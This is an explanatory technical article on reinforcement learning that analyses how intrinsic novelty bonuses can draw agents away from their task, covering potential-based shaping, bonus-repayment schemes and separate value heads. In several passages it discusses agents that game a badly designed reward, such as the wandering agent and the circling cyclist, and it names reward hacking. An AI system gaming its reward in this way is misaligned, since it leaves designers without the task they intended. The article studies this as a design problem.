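# Intrinsic rewards that pull against the task, and separate value heads as a safeguard

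## Intrinsic rewards, value estimates and the gradients that train them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward represents the designer's intended task, such as scoring points in the game or walking as many metres as possible without a fall. When this reward is rare, designers often add another that the agent computes from its own experience, usually a bonus for reaching situations it has seldom met. Researchers call the task reward extrinsic and the added one intrinsic.

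The intrinsic reward helps the agent explore, but it can also draw the agent away from the task. A common precaution is to predict future intrinsic and task rewards separately, so that learning about one does not interfere with what the agent has learned about the other. Judging this precaution requires distinguishing the several ways an agent can be drawn away from the task, because a fix for one may not help with another.

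### Returns, values and the actor-critic loop

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and takes an action, a. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

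The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy, so the correct value changes when the policy changes. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference between the two, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average action in that state.

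Actor-critic methods learn a policy (the actor) and an estimate of its value (the critic) side by side. The actor takes an action, the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, and the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This compares the critic's prediction for s with the reward received plus the critic's prediction for s′. The algorithm moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′) by gradient descent on δ², holding that target fixed. It also changes the actor's parameters in the direction δ∇log π(a|s), which makes the action more probable if δ is positive and less probable if δ is negative. Here δ serves as a one-step estimate of the advantage.

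Suppose an agent walks through three rooms and finds a coin worth 1 when it leaves the last. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the critic is midway through training.

| Room | Reward on leaving | Actual return from here | Critic's estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

All three errors are positive, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat each step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the critic's estimate for room 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.705.

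Now suppose the critic had wrongly valued room 3 at 0.5. The TD error in room 2 becomes 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.15, and the actor becomes less likely to take the step that led to the coin. A bad value estimate can therefore make the policy worse even when the reward is what the designer intended.

This matters more when the algorithm relies heavily on the critic. If the algorithm waits until the episode ends and uses the actual return, the advantage in room 2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, whatever the critic predicts for room 3. However, this estimate is noisy because returns vary a lot between episodes. Generalised advantage estimation, which Murphy describes as a compromise between bias and variance, sums the TD errors of successive steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the faulty critic still gives an advantage of about +0.28 in room 2, close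 to the correct +0.3.

The method looks better in short episodes than it would in long ones, though. A reward 60 steps away enters the sum directly with a weight of at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and the rest of its influence has to come through the critic's value estimates. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, usually computes its advantages with this kind of sum and clips each update to keep the new policy near the old one.

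### Why designers add a second reward

If the agent never meets a reward, r is zero at every step, the critic learns to predict zero, and the TD error is zero, so the actor has nothing to learn from. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent pressing buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million.

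A designer could write a denser reward by hand, with points for every bit of progress. That takes expertise, and Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a badly made reward invites reward hacking, where the agent scores well without doing what the designer meant. An intrinsic reward avoids the handiwork because it does not refer to the task at all. It pays for behaviour that tends to be useful whatever the task, exploration above all. The agent then trains on the mixed reward

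r = r_E + βr_I

where r_E is the extrinsic reward, r_I the intrinsic reward and β a weight. Notation varies. Yu and colleagues use weights λ and 1 − λ, which comes to the same thing, up to overall scale, with β = λ/(1 − λ). Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, a study and software library of intrinsic-reward methods, let β shrink by a fixed proportion at each step. Most methods, however, keep β constant and leave the designer to tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also warns that a badly weighted bonus can leave the agent worse off than the task reward alone.

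In the three-room example, suppose the agent also earns novelty bonuses of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for its three steps, and β = 0.5. The mixed return from room 1 is then 1.14, of which 0.81 comes from the coin and 0.33 from novelty. On the tenth walk through the same rooms, the coin still contributes 0.81, but novelty may contribute almost nothing. A critic trained on the mixed reward therefore has to follow a changing target even though the task is the same.

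The simplest novelty bonus uses counts. An agent that has visited a state n times earns 1/n or 1/√n for the next visit, so after 100 visits the bonus is 0.01 or 0.1. This works when there are few enough states to list. In a video game, nearly every screen differs from every other by at least one pixel, so almost all counts stay at zero or one. Designers instead use pseudo-counts, which are estimated with a statistical model of past observations.

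With a prediction-error bonus, the agent instead trains a model to predict something about its experience, such as the next observation given the current one and the action, and receives the model's error as a reward. The error is small in familiar situations and large in new ones. Anything inherently random also produces large errors, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

An agent can maximise a count bonus or a prediction-error bonus and still explore badly, whatever the effect on the task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines exploration by how well an agent's experience could substitute for the experience it would have had under other policies. The paper gives one simple environment in which policies that maximise either bonus explore less well by this definition than they could have.

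### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) is a prediction-error bonus designed to avoid the noisy-TV problem, and research on separate value estimates often uses it. Burda and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. They create a target network f with random weights and never train it. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular but are always the same for the same observation.
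2. They create a predictor network f̂ and train it, on the observations the agent meets, to reproduce the target's output.
3. When the agent arrives at a new observation s′, the bonus is the squared error ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².
4. They divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, because raw errors differ widely between games and between stages of training.
5. They also standardise the observations that go into both networks, subtracting the running mean, dividing by the running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5.

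Standardising the observations matters because the frozen target cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. Without this step, its output may hardly vary from one observation to the next. Yuan and colleagues found that RND earned nothing in *Super Mario Bros.* when they scaled pixels to the range 0 to 1 instead.

To check that the error tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of its training examples rose. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus spiked when the agent picked up an object or narrowly escaped an enemy, and also when it lost a life, because the bonus measures novelty regardless of whether the event is good or bad for the task.

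The bonus also fades as the predictor learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of the method's two serious drawbacks, because the agent loses its incentive to explore. The fading may help with the task, since a bonus that disappears cannot distort the objective permanently. It is hard to judge from the raw errors how quickly the bonus loses influence, because the divisor in step 4 changes with the size of the bonus. A fixed β therefore does not fix the ratio of novelty reward to task reward. By default, Burda and colleagues weight the extrinsic reward 2 and the intrinsic reward 1, or β = 0.5 after rescaling.

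The name RND refers only to the bonus, and the agents that use it can differ widely in other ways. The original agent has two value heads, which let it combine intrinsic returns that continue past "game over" with extrinsic returns that stop there. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses one value head, stops both returns at the end of the episode and normalises the bonus differently. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), which studies teams of agents that learn action values, simply adds the bonus to the task reward. A result for "RND" may therefore come from an agent with or without separate value estimates.

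### Three layouts for the critic

In a value network, the lower layers (the trunk) turn an observation into features, and the output layer (a head) turns those features into a number. Designers who use a mixed reward have three main ways to arrange these parts.

With a single head, the critic predicts the mixed return. It has one TD error, computed from r_E + βr_I, and the gradient updates both the head and the trunk. If the error is +0.2, we can't tell from that number whether the coin or the novelty caused it.

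When two value heads share a trunk, one head, V_E, predicts the extrinsic return and the other, V_I, predicts the intrinsic return. Each head has its own TD error, computed from its own reward and optionally its own discount factor. Each head's loss updates that head and the trunk, but not the other head. Both losses therefore change the features that both heads use.

With separate networks, the extrinsic and intrinsic value estimates each have their own trunk. Each loss updates only its own network, so gradients from one reward's loss don't change the value estimate for the other reward.

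| Layout | Value loss | Parameters it updates |
|---|---|---|
| One head | Mixed | Trunk and the single head |
| Two heads, shared trunk | Extrinsic | Trunk and extrinsic head |
| | Intrinsic | Trunk and intrinsic head |
| Two separate networks | Extrinsic | Extrinsic network only |
| | Intrinsic | Intrinsic network only |

The actor may have its own network or be another head on the critic's trunk. Murphy notes that sharing a trunk is common and requires a single loss in which the designer weights the critic's error against the actor's objective. Policy gradients then change the trunk too, so even an agent with a single value head has several sources of gradient competing for the same features.

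Published descriptions do not always make it clear whether value estimates share parameters. *SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot to play soccer, using a "skill-specific critic" for each skill, such as dribbling or shooting. These critics are separate heads on a shared feature extractor. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which trains a legged robot to ride a skateboard, uses a value network for each of three groups of rewards and adds their losses into one total. Adding the losses is harmless because only shared parameters link value estimates. Where networks share none, the gradient of each loss reaches only its own network.

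All three layouts have one actor and one policy update. An agent with two estimates computes an extrinsic advantage A_E and an intrinsic advantage A_I, then updates the policy with a weighted sum of them, A_E + βA_I in the simplest case. *RobotKeyframing* (2024), which trains a separate value network for each group of rewards, normalises each group's advantages before adding them. *Agent57* (2020), an Atari agent that learns action values and has no separate actor, likewise estimates extrinsic and intrinsic action values separately and chooses actions by their weighted sum. Both critics learn from the same experience, which the one policy generates. V_E therefore estimates how much task reward the agent will collect under a policy that the bonus has helped to shape, not how much it could collect if it ignored novelty.

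### Three problems that go by one name

Objective divergence occurs when the best policy for the mixed reward is not a best policy for the task. Suppose wandering gives a weighted bonus of 0.2 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 this is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so an agent that maximises the mixed reward will wander forever instead of leaving through the door, which would end the episode with a coin worth 1. This can happen even when every value estimate is exact. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and that if the change persists, it may bias the trained policy away from the task's optimum.

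Value interference occurs when training the value estimate for one reward makes the estimate for the other worse. For example, suppose a shared trunk produces a single feature of size 1, and the extrinsic and intrinsic heads have weights of 0.8 and 0.5, so that V_E = 0.8 and V_I = 0.5. V_E is exactly right, but the target for V_I is 1. One gradient step on half the squared intrinsic error, with a learning rate of 0.2, raises the feature to 1.05 and V_E to 0.84. V_E is now wrong, although no extrinsic reward has changed. Later extrinsic updates will correct such errors, so they harm the actor only if they are large enough and last long enough. In real networks, training one estimate can also improve the other, because features learned for one reward may help to predict the other.

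Policy-gradient conflict occurs when a small gradient step that raises intrinsic return lowers extrinsic return, meaning that the gradients of the two returns with respect to the policy's parameters have a negative inner product. For example, going left at a fork might have an extrinsic advantage of +0.3 and an intrinsic advantage of −0.5. At β = 1 these sum to −0.2, so the actor learns to go left less often. As before, this can happen even when the value estimates are perfect.

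Each of these problems can occur with or without the others. A fading bonus may make the policy gradients conflict for thousands of updates without causing lasting divergence, because the task's best policy can still be the final optimum. Using two separate networks prevents interference through shared parameters, but the agent in the wandering example would still wander.

Advocates of separate value estimates often don't specify which problem they expect them to solve. Ye and colleagues, who are clearer than most, write that fitting different returns with one critic can cause "value interference and biased advantage estimates". *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023) gives a related reason, that summing a steady task reward and a shifting curiosity reward makes an unstable target, and adds that separate heads can learn at different rates. *Explicit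 Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), on image generators trained with several rewards, credits separate heads with reducing "interference between heterogeneous objectives", which could equally mean corrupted value estimates or conflicting policy updates. Yuan and colleagues warn that summing the rewards may produce "fuzzy value functions and suboptimal policies", and expect "cleaner learning dynamics" from two value functions. A fuzzy value function presumably results from value interference or from a single critic being trained on a moving target. A suboptimal policy could result from either of these or from conflicting policy updates.

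## Theory: when added rewards change the best policy

The wandering agent described above stays away from the coin even with exact value estimates, because the bonus is too large. A short calculation gives the bonus size at which this starts.

### The goal against endless wandering

An agent stands T steps from a goal. Reaching the goal pays R = 1 and ends the episode. Until then, every step pays a weighted novelty bonus βb, whether or not it leads towards the goal, and the bonus never runs out. The agent can wander forever or go straight to the goal. The mixed returns of the two plans are:

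Wandering = βb + γβb + γ²βb + … = βb/(1 − γ)

Goal = βb(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀR

The goal plan collects T steps of bonus and then R. The difference between the plans is

Wandering − Goal = γᵀ(βb/(1 − γ) − R)

Since γᵀ is positive, wandering earns a higher return than going to the goal whenever βb exceeds (1 − γ)R, however far away the goal is. When the agent is about to reach the goal, wandering for one more step earns βb and delays R by a step, which lowers the reward's discounted value by (1 − γ)R. The agent faces the same choice after each extra step, so if βb is larger, its best policy is to wander forever.

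With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01:

| Bonus per step (βb) | Wandering | Goal, T = 10 | Goal, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.63 |

At βb = 0.02 and T = 10, wandering is worth 2.0 and going to the goal about 1.10. The agent therefore gets more mixed reward by never going to the goal, even though the reward there is fifty times the reward for a step of wandering.

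A more patient agent is easier to distract, because the threshold for the bonus falls from 0.01 at γ = 0.99 to 0.001 at γ = 0.999. But sparse tasks need a patient agent, since a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is now worth less than 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.61 at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises γ to make distant rewards count therefore has to shrink the bonus too.

The calculation assumes that the walk to the goal is as novel as any other walk, which is probably false late in training. If the familiar route earns no bonus, the goal plan is worth only γᵀR, and wandering has the higher return once βb exceeds (1 − γ)γᵀR. For a goal 100 steps away, that lowers the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.0037.

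An added reward below the threshold doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy harder to learn. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) used the same condition to design a deliberately useless reward for a grid world with an invisible path. The agent receives about 0.0008 whenever it steps back onto a tile it already knows. At γ = 0.995, collecting this reward forever would give a return of 0.16, compared with 1 for completing the path, so the best policy stays the same. Even so, success rates for five network architectures with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%.

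### When the divergence lasts

Most novelty bonuses fade with repeated visits. Suppose the agent keeps a lifelong count, n, of its visits to each room, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. A bonus of 1/n falls to 0.01 after about 100 visits, and the room is then no longer worth a detour. A bonus of 1/√n takes about 10,000 visits to fall that far. Once every room has passed that point, going to the goal is again the best plan, so the bonus has only delayed learning. But with 1,000 rooms, the delay may last 100,000 visits in the first case and 10 million in the second. If training stops before then, the agent will still be wandering instead of going to the goal.

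Some counts restart with each episode. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, work out what this does to an agent that earns α/n for its nth visit to a tile. If the agent has visited its present tile n times and is about to reach a goal worth 1, it gains by stalling for t steps when

1 − γᵗ < α/(n + 1) + αγ/(n + 2) + … + αγᵗ⁻¹/(n + t)

The left side is the return lost to the delay, and the right side is the bonus for stalling. Because 1 − γᵗ equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹), each further step of stalling increases the total return as long as its bonus exceeds 1 − γ, the same threshold as before. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, one of the settings in the paper, the first three stalled steps on a fresh tile increase the return and the fourth leaves it unchanged. The divergence is mild, since the best policy still reaches the goal eventually.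 But more training won't remove it, because the count restarts every time.

The noisy-TV problem can keep even a lifelong prediction-error bonus from fading. A bonus for information gain avoids this because it rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about how the environment works, and observing random noise eventually stops reducing that uncertainty. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that this bonus tends to zero as data accumulate, and that values under the mixed reward then converge to those under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the model can represent the environment and that the agent's prior beliefs meet some standard conditions.

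However, convergence may be very slow. In the paper's analysis, the bonus shrinks with the number of observations N at the rate N^(−1/(2 + d/k)), where d is the number of input dimensions and k measures how smooth the environment's dynamics are. A tenfold reduction in the bonus takes 10,000 times as much data if d/k is 2, and ten billion times as much if d/k is 8. These rates are for data collected passively, and an agent that seeks out informative data may do better.

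The wandering result also depends on the goal ending the episode. If the agent can collect R and then keep wandering, it loses no novelty by collecting R first, and this plan returns γᵀR more than endless wandering for any β. If it can stay at the goal and collect R at every step, wandering is better only when βb exceeds R, a threshold 100 times higher at γ = 0.99. The original RND agent benefits similarly because its intrinsic returns continue past "game over", so it loses no future novelty by finishing an episode, provided the next episode offers just as much.

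### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right followed by a step left now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by going back and forth forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step to the left, the same round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the added rewards.

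Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule, potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a path of N steps, the discounted sum of these added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

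The terms in between cancel, so the sum is called telescoping. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term if the potential is bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer sets the potential to zero at the end, which makes the first term zero. In both cases, the return of every policy from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), so the best policy doesn't change.

The same argument works from any state and for any policy. Q(s,a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change. An actor with exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without the shaping reward.

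Shaping can still help because a real critic's initial value estimates are wrong. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its action values. The ideal potential is the task's optimal value function, because the correct values in the shaped task are then zero everywhere under the best policy. The designer rarely knows that function but can sometimes approximate it. For a grid world in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

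Conversely, they proved that, apart from rescaling, any change to the reward that lacks the potential-based form may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. Such a change may still leave a particular task's best policy the same, as it does in the wandering example below the threshold. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

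### Making the agent pay back its bonuses

Curiosity bonuses usually lack the potential-based form. They reward the agent for entering new territory and subtract nothing when it leaves, so a round trip increases its total reward. They also depend on the agent's past, because the second visit to a room brings a smaller bonus than the first, and no fixed function of the state can produce that difference. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither of the two bonuses they test, E3B and NovelD, is potential-based.

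*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a method for converting intrinsic rewards into a potential-based form. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all. For a bonus received k steps earlier, it subtracts 1/γᵏ times the original amount. This exactly offsets the discounting, so the bonus adds nothing to the return from the start of the episode.

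Generalised reward matching, which Forbes and colleagues introduced later, lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. In the three-room example, where γ is 0.9 and the weighted bonuses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, two possible schedules look like this:

| Step | Original bonus | Repaid at the end (PBIM) | Repaid one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
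| 3 | 0.05 | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Discounted total | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

In both schedules, the last bonus cancels at once because no later step remains. The coin still contributes 0.81.

An agent halfway through an episode cannot avoid the remaining subtractions for past bonuses by acting differently. The amounts of those bonuses are fixed, and each subtraction is scaled up to offset discounting, so delaying it gains nothing. Any bonus the agent earns from now on will also be subtracted in full, so future bonuses add nothing to its return. The discounted total still to be subtracted for past bonuses is therefore the same for every action, and the ranking of actions depends only on the task.

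This guarantee holds only if the schedule subtracts each bonus exactly once, and never before the agent has received it. The bonus at each step may depend on what the agent has done so far, but not on what it will do later. Counts and RND meet this condition, but most versions of empowerment, a bonus for how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes next, do not. The episode also has to end, because an agent that wanders forever never reaches the step at which its bonuses would be subtracted.

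A time limit solves that last problem but can make the final penalty extremely large. Suppose the wanderer receives a bonus of 0.02 per step at γ = 0.99 and the episode ends after 1,000 steps. PBIM then subtracts about 46,000 from the reward at the last step, in a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. This is harmless with exact arithmetic and exact values, but a learned critic would have to handle it. Subtracting each bonus ten steps later instead keeps the penalties to about 1.1 times the original bonuses.

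Taking the bonus back early has a drawback, though. The converted bonus encourages exploration only until the critic learns that it will be taken back, and this is easier to learn when it happens early. In tests on small grid worlds, most versions led to shorter routes than the raw bonus did. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) found in *Minding Motivation* that reward matching reduced reward hacking only in some settings.

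Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to cancelling a bonus at the end of each episode if the bonus measures the value of information, because what the agent has learned stays useful in the next episode. They let the potential depend on the agent's entire training history. If this potential never decreases and has an upper limit, then for any tolerance ε, after some point in training, the policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the task's best. One such potential is the number of different levers, out of 100, that an agent has tried. The count can't rise above 100, so it eventually stops favouring one policy over another.

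This guarantee is weaker than exact invariance, since the best policy may differ for a while and the theorem doesn't limit how long. Prediction error also goes up and down, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions as it stands. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting it into two parts: an ordinary potential based on a fixed model's error in each state, and a historical one based on the best accuracy the learned model has reached so far. Watching a random television screen can't keep raising that accuracy, so the agent gains nothing by staying.

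Other methods reduce β to zero during training or adjust it by constrained optimisation. Forbes and colleagues accept that reducing β to zero preserves the best policy, but point out that it does so by removing the bonus from part of training.

### Exploring badly for an exploration bonus

These corrections protect the task, but they don't ensure that the bonus leads to good exploration. Viteri and colleagues constructed an environment where several bonuses fail to produce good exploration even though there is no task to neglect. The environment is a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the machine's display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The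 agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

Inspection is more informative than play mode. An agent that inspects can simulate the kind of history it would have had in play mode by generating display output from the known rule and adding what it observed of the alarm. An agent in play mode can't reliably do better than a coin toss at guessing what inspection would have revealed, because however long the alarm stays silent, it may still ring later or may never ring.

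Three kinds of bonus nevertheless favour play. A count bonus favours it over any horizon of at least 64 steps, because a blank display keeps producing the same observation. Two rewards for hard-to-predict observations favour it at every discount factor, because the active display is random. So does empowerment, because only the active display responds to the agent's buttons. In each case, every policy that maximises the objective skips inspection.

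Information gain does better, favouring inspection at any discount factor below 1. It fails only if the agent sums its information gain forever without discounting. Every policy then earns two bits in total, because the average uncertainty eventually disappears in play mode too, and the objective no longer distinguishes between them. But if there are finitely many environments, and the agent considers each one possible at the start, undiscounted information gain always ranks a more informative policy higher.

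Other measures of learning can fail even with a finite number of environments. Suppose there are four unknown bits, and the agent can learn either all four at once or only three of them, one after another. One reward in the study adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the 16 possibilities. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three bits one at a time earns 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn less.

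Viteri and colleagues compute exact optima in environments they built for the purpose, without training any agents. Their results show that an agent can maximise an exploration bonus and still explore poorly. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because an agent in training might come across the missing information before it settles on a policy. Reward matching wouldn't improve exploration here, because it removes the bonus's effect on the best policy without making the bonus more informative.

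### When a different reward serves the designer better

In their work on optimal rewards, Singh, Lewis and Barto, and later Sorg, challenge the idea that an agent should always receive the designer's reward. They separate the designer from the agent, a distinction that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also mentions. The designer looks for the reward that leads this particular agent to collect the most task reward, and that reward may differ from the task reward. According to a summary by Lidayan and colleagues, the best choice depends on regularities across the environments the agent will meet and on the agent's properties.

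A substitute reward may help a limited agent a lot, but it would not help a perfect agent, which already does as well as possible on the task reward. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes Sorg's version of the problem, in which an agent does poorly at a task if it optimises the reward it observes, so the designer finds another reward that lets it learn the task. The agent may be limited in its planning or reasoning, or it may see only part of its environment.

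The same bonus can help a short-sighted agent and harm a far-sighted one. Suppose an agent that can plan only three steps ahead is in an endless corridor, ten steps from a door with a coin worth 1 behind it, and taking the coin ends the episode. With the task reward alone, the agent sees no reward within reach and has no reason to prefer one direction. If it also gets 0.02 for every new tile, it walks down the corridor. Once the coin is three steps away, it compares 1 for the coin with 0.06 for three new tiles and takes the coin. A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99 would instead walk past the door and continue forever, because endless new tiles are worth 2.0 by the earlier calculation.

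Malegaonkar and colleagues found something similar in trained agents. In the grid world with the invisible path, they added a small penalty for stepping off the path, which left the theoretical best policy unchanged. All the agents learned to avoid exploring and never completed the path. When the researchers also added E3B, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, the five architectures with memory succeeded in 17–58% of test episodes. But when the task already rewarded each step of progress along the path, adding E3B lowered success for four of the five.

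If the designer knew where the door was, potential-based shaping could help both agents in the corridor. A potential that rises towards the door would guide the short-sighted agent without changing the far-sighted agent's best policy. Designers often use novelty bonuses because they don't have this kind of knowledge. They then have to judge the bonus by how much task reward their particular agent collects, and judge it again when they change the agent, because an agent with a longer horizon may exploit a bonus that was harmless before.

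## Theory: what splitting the value estimate changes

Estimating the two rewards separately won't contain a harmful bonus if the agent is already optimising its mixed reward correctly. *Goal Hijacking*, a blog post on agents that abandon their task for an intrinsic reward, recommends separate value functions for "preventing the intrinsic value from silently corrupting the extrinsic value calculation". But the post also explains that such an agent is optimising its mixed reward correctly, so a more accurate calculation won't bring it back to its task.

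### The value of a sum

Take any fixed policy and use one discount factor γ for both rewards. The value of a state under the mixed reward is

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ(r_E,t + βr_I,t)] = E[Σ γᵗr_E,t] + βE[Σ γᵗr_I,t] = V_E(s) + βV_I(s)

where E[…] is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The middle step uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which is true even if the two rewards tend to arrive together. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the same for action values and any number of rewards, so Q = Q_E + βQ_I. Subtracting the state values gives the advantages:

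A = Q − V = (Q_E − V_E) + β(Q_I − V_I) = A_E + βA_I

The critic affects the actor only through the advantages. With exact values, the weighted sum of A_E and A_I equals the advantage from a single head for every action in every state, so the policy updates and the resulting policies are identical. In the earlier example, the agent is ten steps from its goal, with a bonus of 0.02 per step and γ = 0.99. A single head estimates the value of wandering at 2.00 and of going to the goal at about 1.10. Two heads split these estimates into 0 + 2.00 for wandering and about 0.90 + 0.19 for going to the goal. The agent wanders in both cases, so splitting the value estimate can't fix objective divergence.

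Splitting does make the divergence easier to notice. A single estimate of 2.00 gives no sign of a problem, while an extrinsic estimate of 0 shows that the agent expects no task reward. MacGlashan and colleagues use separate estimates mainly for this diagnosis. They measure a reward's influence by how much the direction of the policy update would change without it. A reward can have a large value but little influence if the agent receives it regardless of its actions. In a simulated walking task, they found that the penalty for falling had far more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward, and the agent often stood still. They used this diagnosis to change the penalty's weight, starting it at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training, and this change led the agent to make more progress early on.

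Separate estimates also make such a change easier. If the designer lowers β from 0.5 to 0.1 in the three-room example, the value of room 1 under the current policy falls from 1.14 to 0.88, because novelty adds 0.07 instead of 0.33. Two heads give the new value immediately because neither head's target depends on β, while a single head has to learn it. However, 0.88 is the old policy's value under the new weights, so it doesn't show how the agent will behave after more training.

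The equality also holds for some inexact estimates. Suppose V, V_E and V_I are each tables with one number per state, V starts equal to V_E + βV_I, and all three use the same learning rate. The TD errors then satisfy δ = δ_E + βδ_I at every step, so V stays equal to V_E + βV_I throughout training, even when the estimates are wrong. Any difference between using one estimate and two must come from something outside this setup, such as the neural network, the optimiser or a nonlinear step in the algorithm.

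Robotics designers often take one such step, normalising each group's advantages before adding them. If A_E has a standard deviation of 0.1 and A_I has a standard deviation of 1, dividing each by its own standard deviation makes the task count ten times as much relative to novelty, just as dividing β by ten would. This may help the task, but if the agent has found no task reward yet, A_E contains only estimation errors, and normalising makes those errors as large as the novelty signal.

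Soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower estimate because critics tend to overestimate. Suppose one copy estimates 3 for the extrinsic reward and 1 for the intrinsic, and the other estimates 2 and 3. With β = 1 the totals are 4 and 5, so the algorithm should use 4. Taking the lower estimate for each reward separately gives 2 + 1 = 3, a total that neither copy predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this by taking both estimates from the copy with the lower total.

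### The equivalence proof for Agent57

The argument so far concerns a fixed policy, but an agent changes its policy as its estimates improve. The appendix to *Agent57* covers this case for agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value. At each round, the agent does the following:

1. It picks, in every state, the action with the highest Q_E + βQ_I. Call this policy π.
2. It replaces Q_E with r_E + γP^πQ_E, where P^πQ_E is the expected value of Q_E at the next step if the agent follows π.
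3. It replaces Q_I with r_I + γP^πQ_I, using the same π.

Adding β times the third line to the second gives

Q_E + βQ_I ← r_E + βr_I + γP^π(Q_E + βQ_I)

This is value iteration, the standard update for a single action value trained on the mixed reward. It converges from any starting point to the optimal action values for that reward. The separate estimates therefore lead to the same behaviour as a single one, and if the best policy for the mixed reward is to wander, both agents learn to wander.

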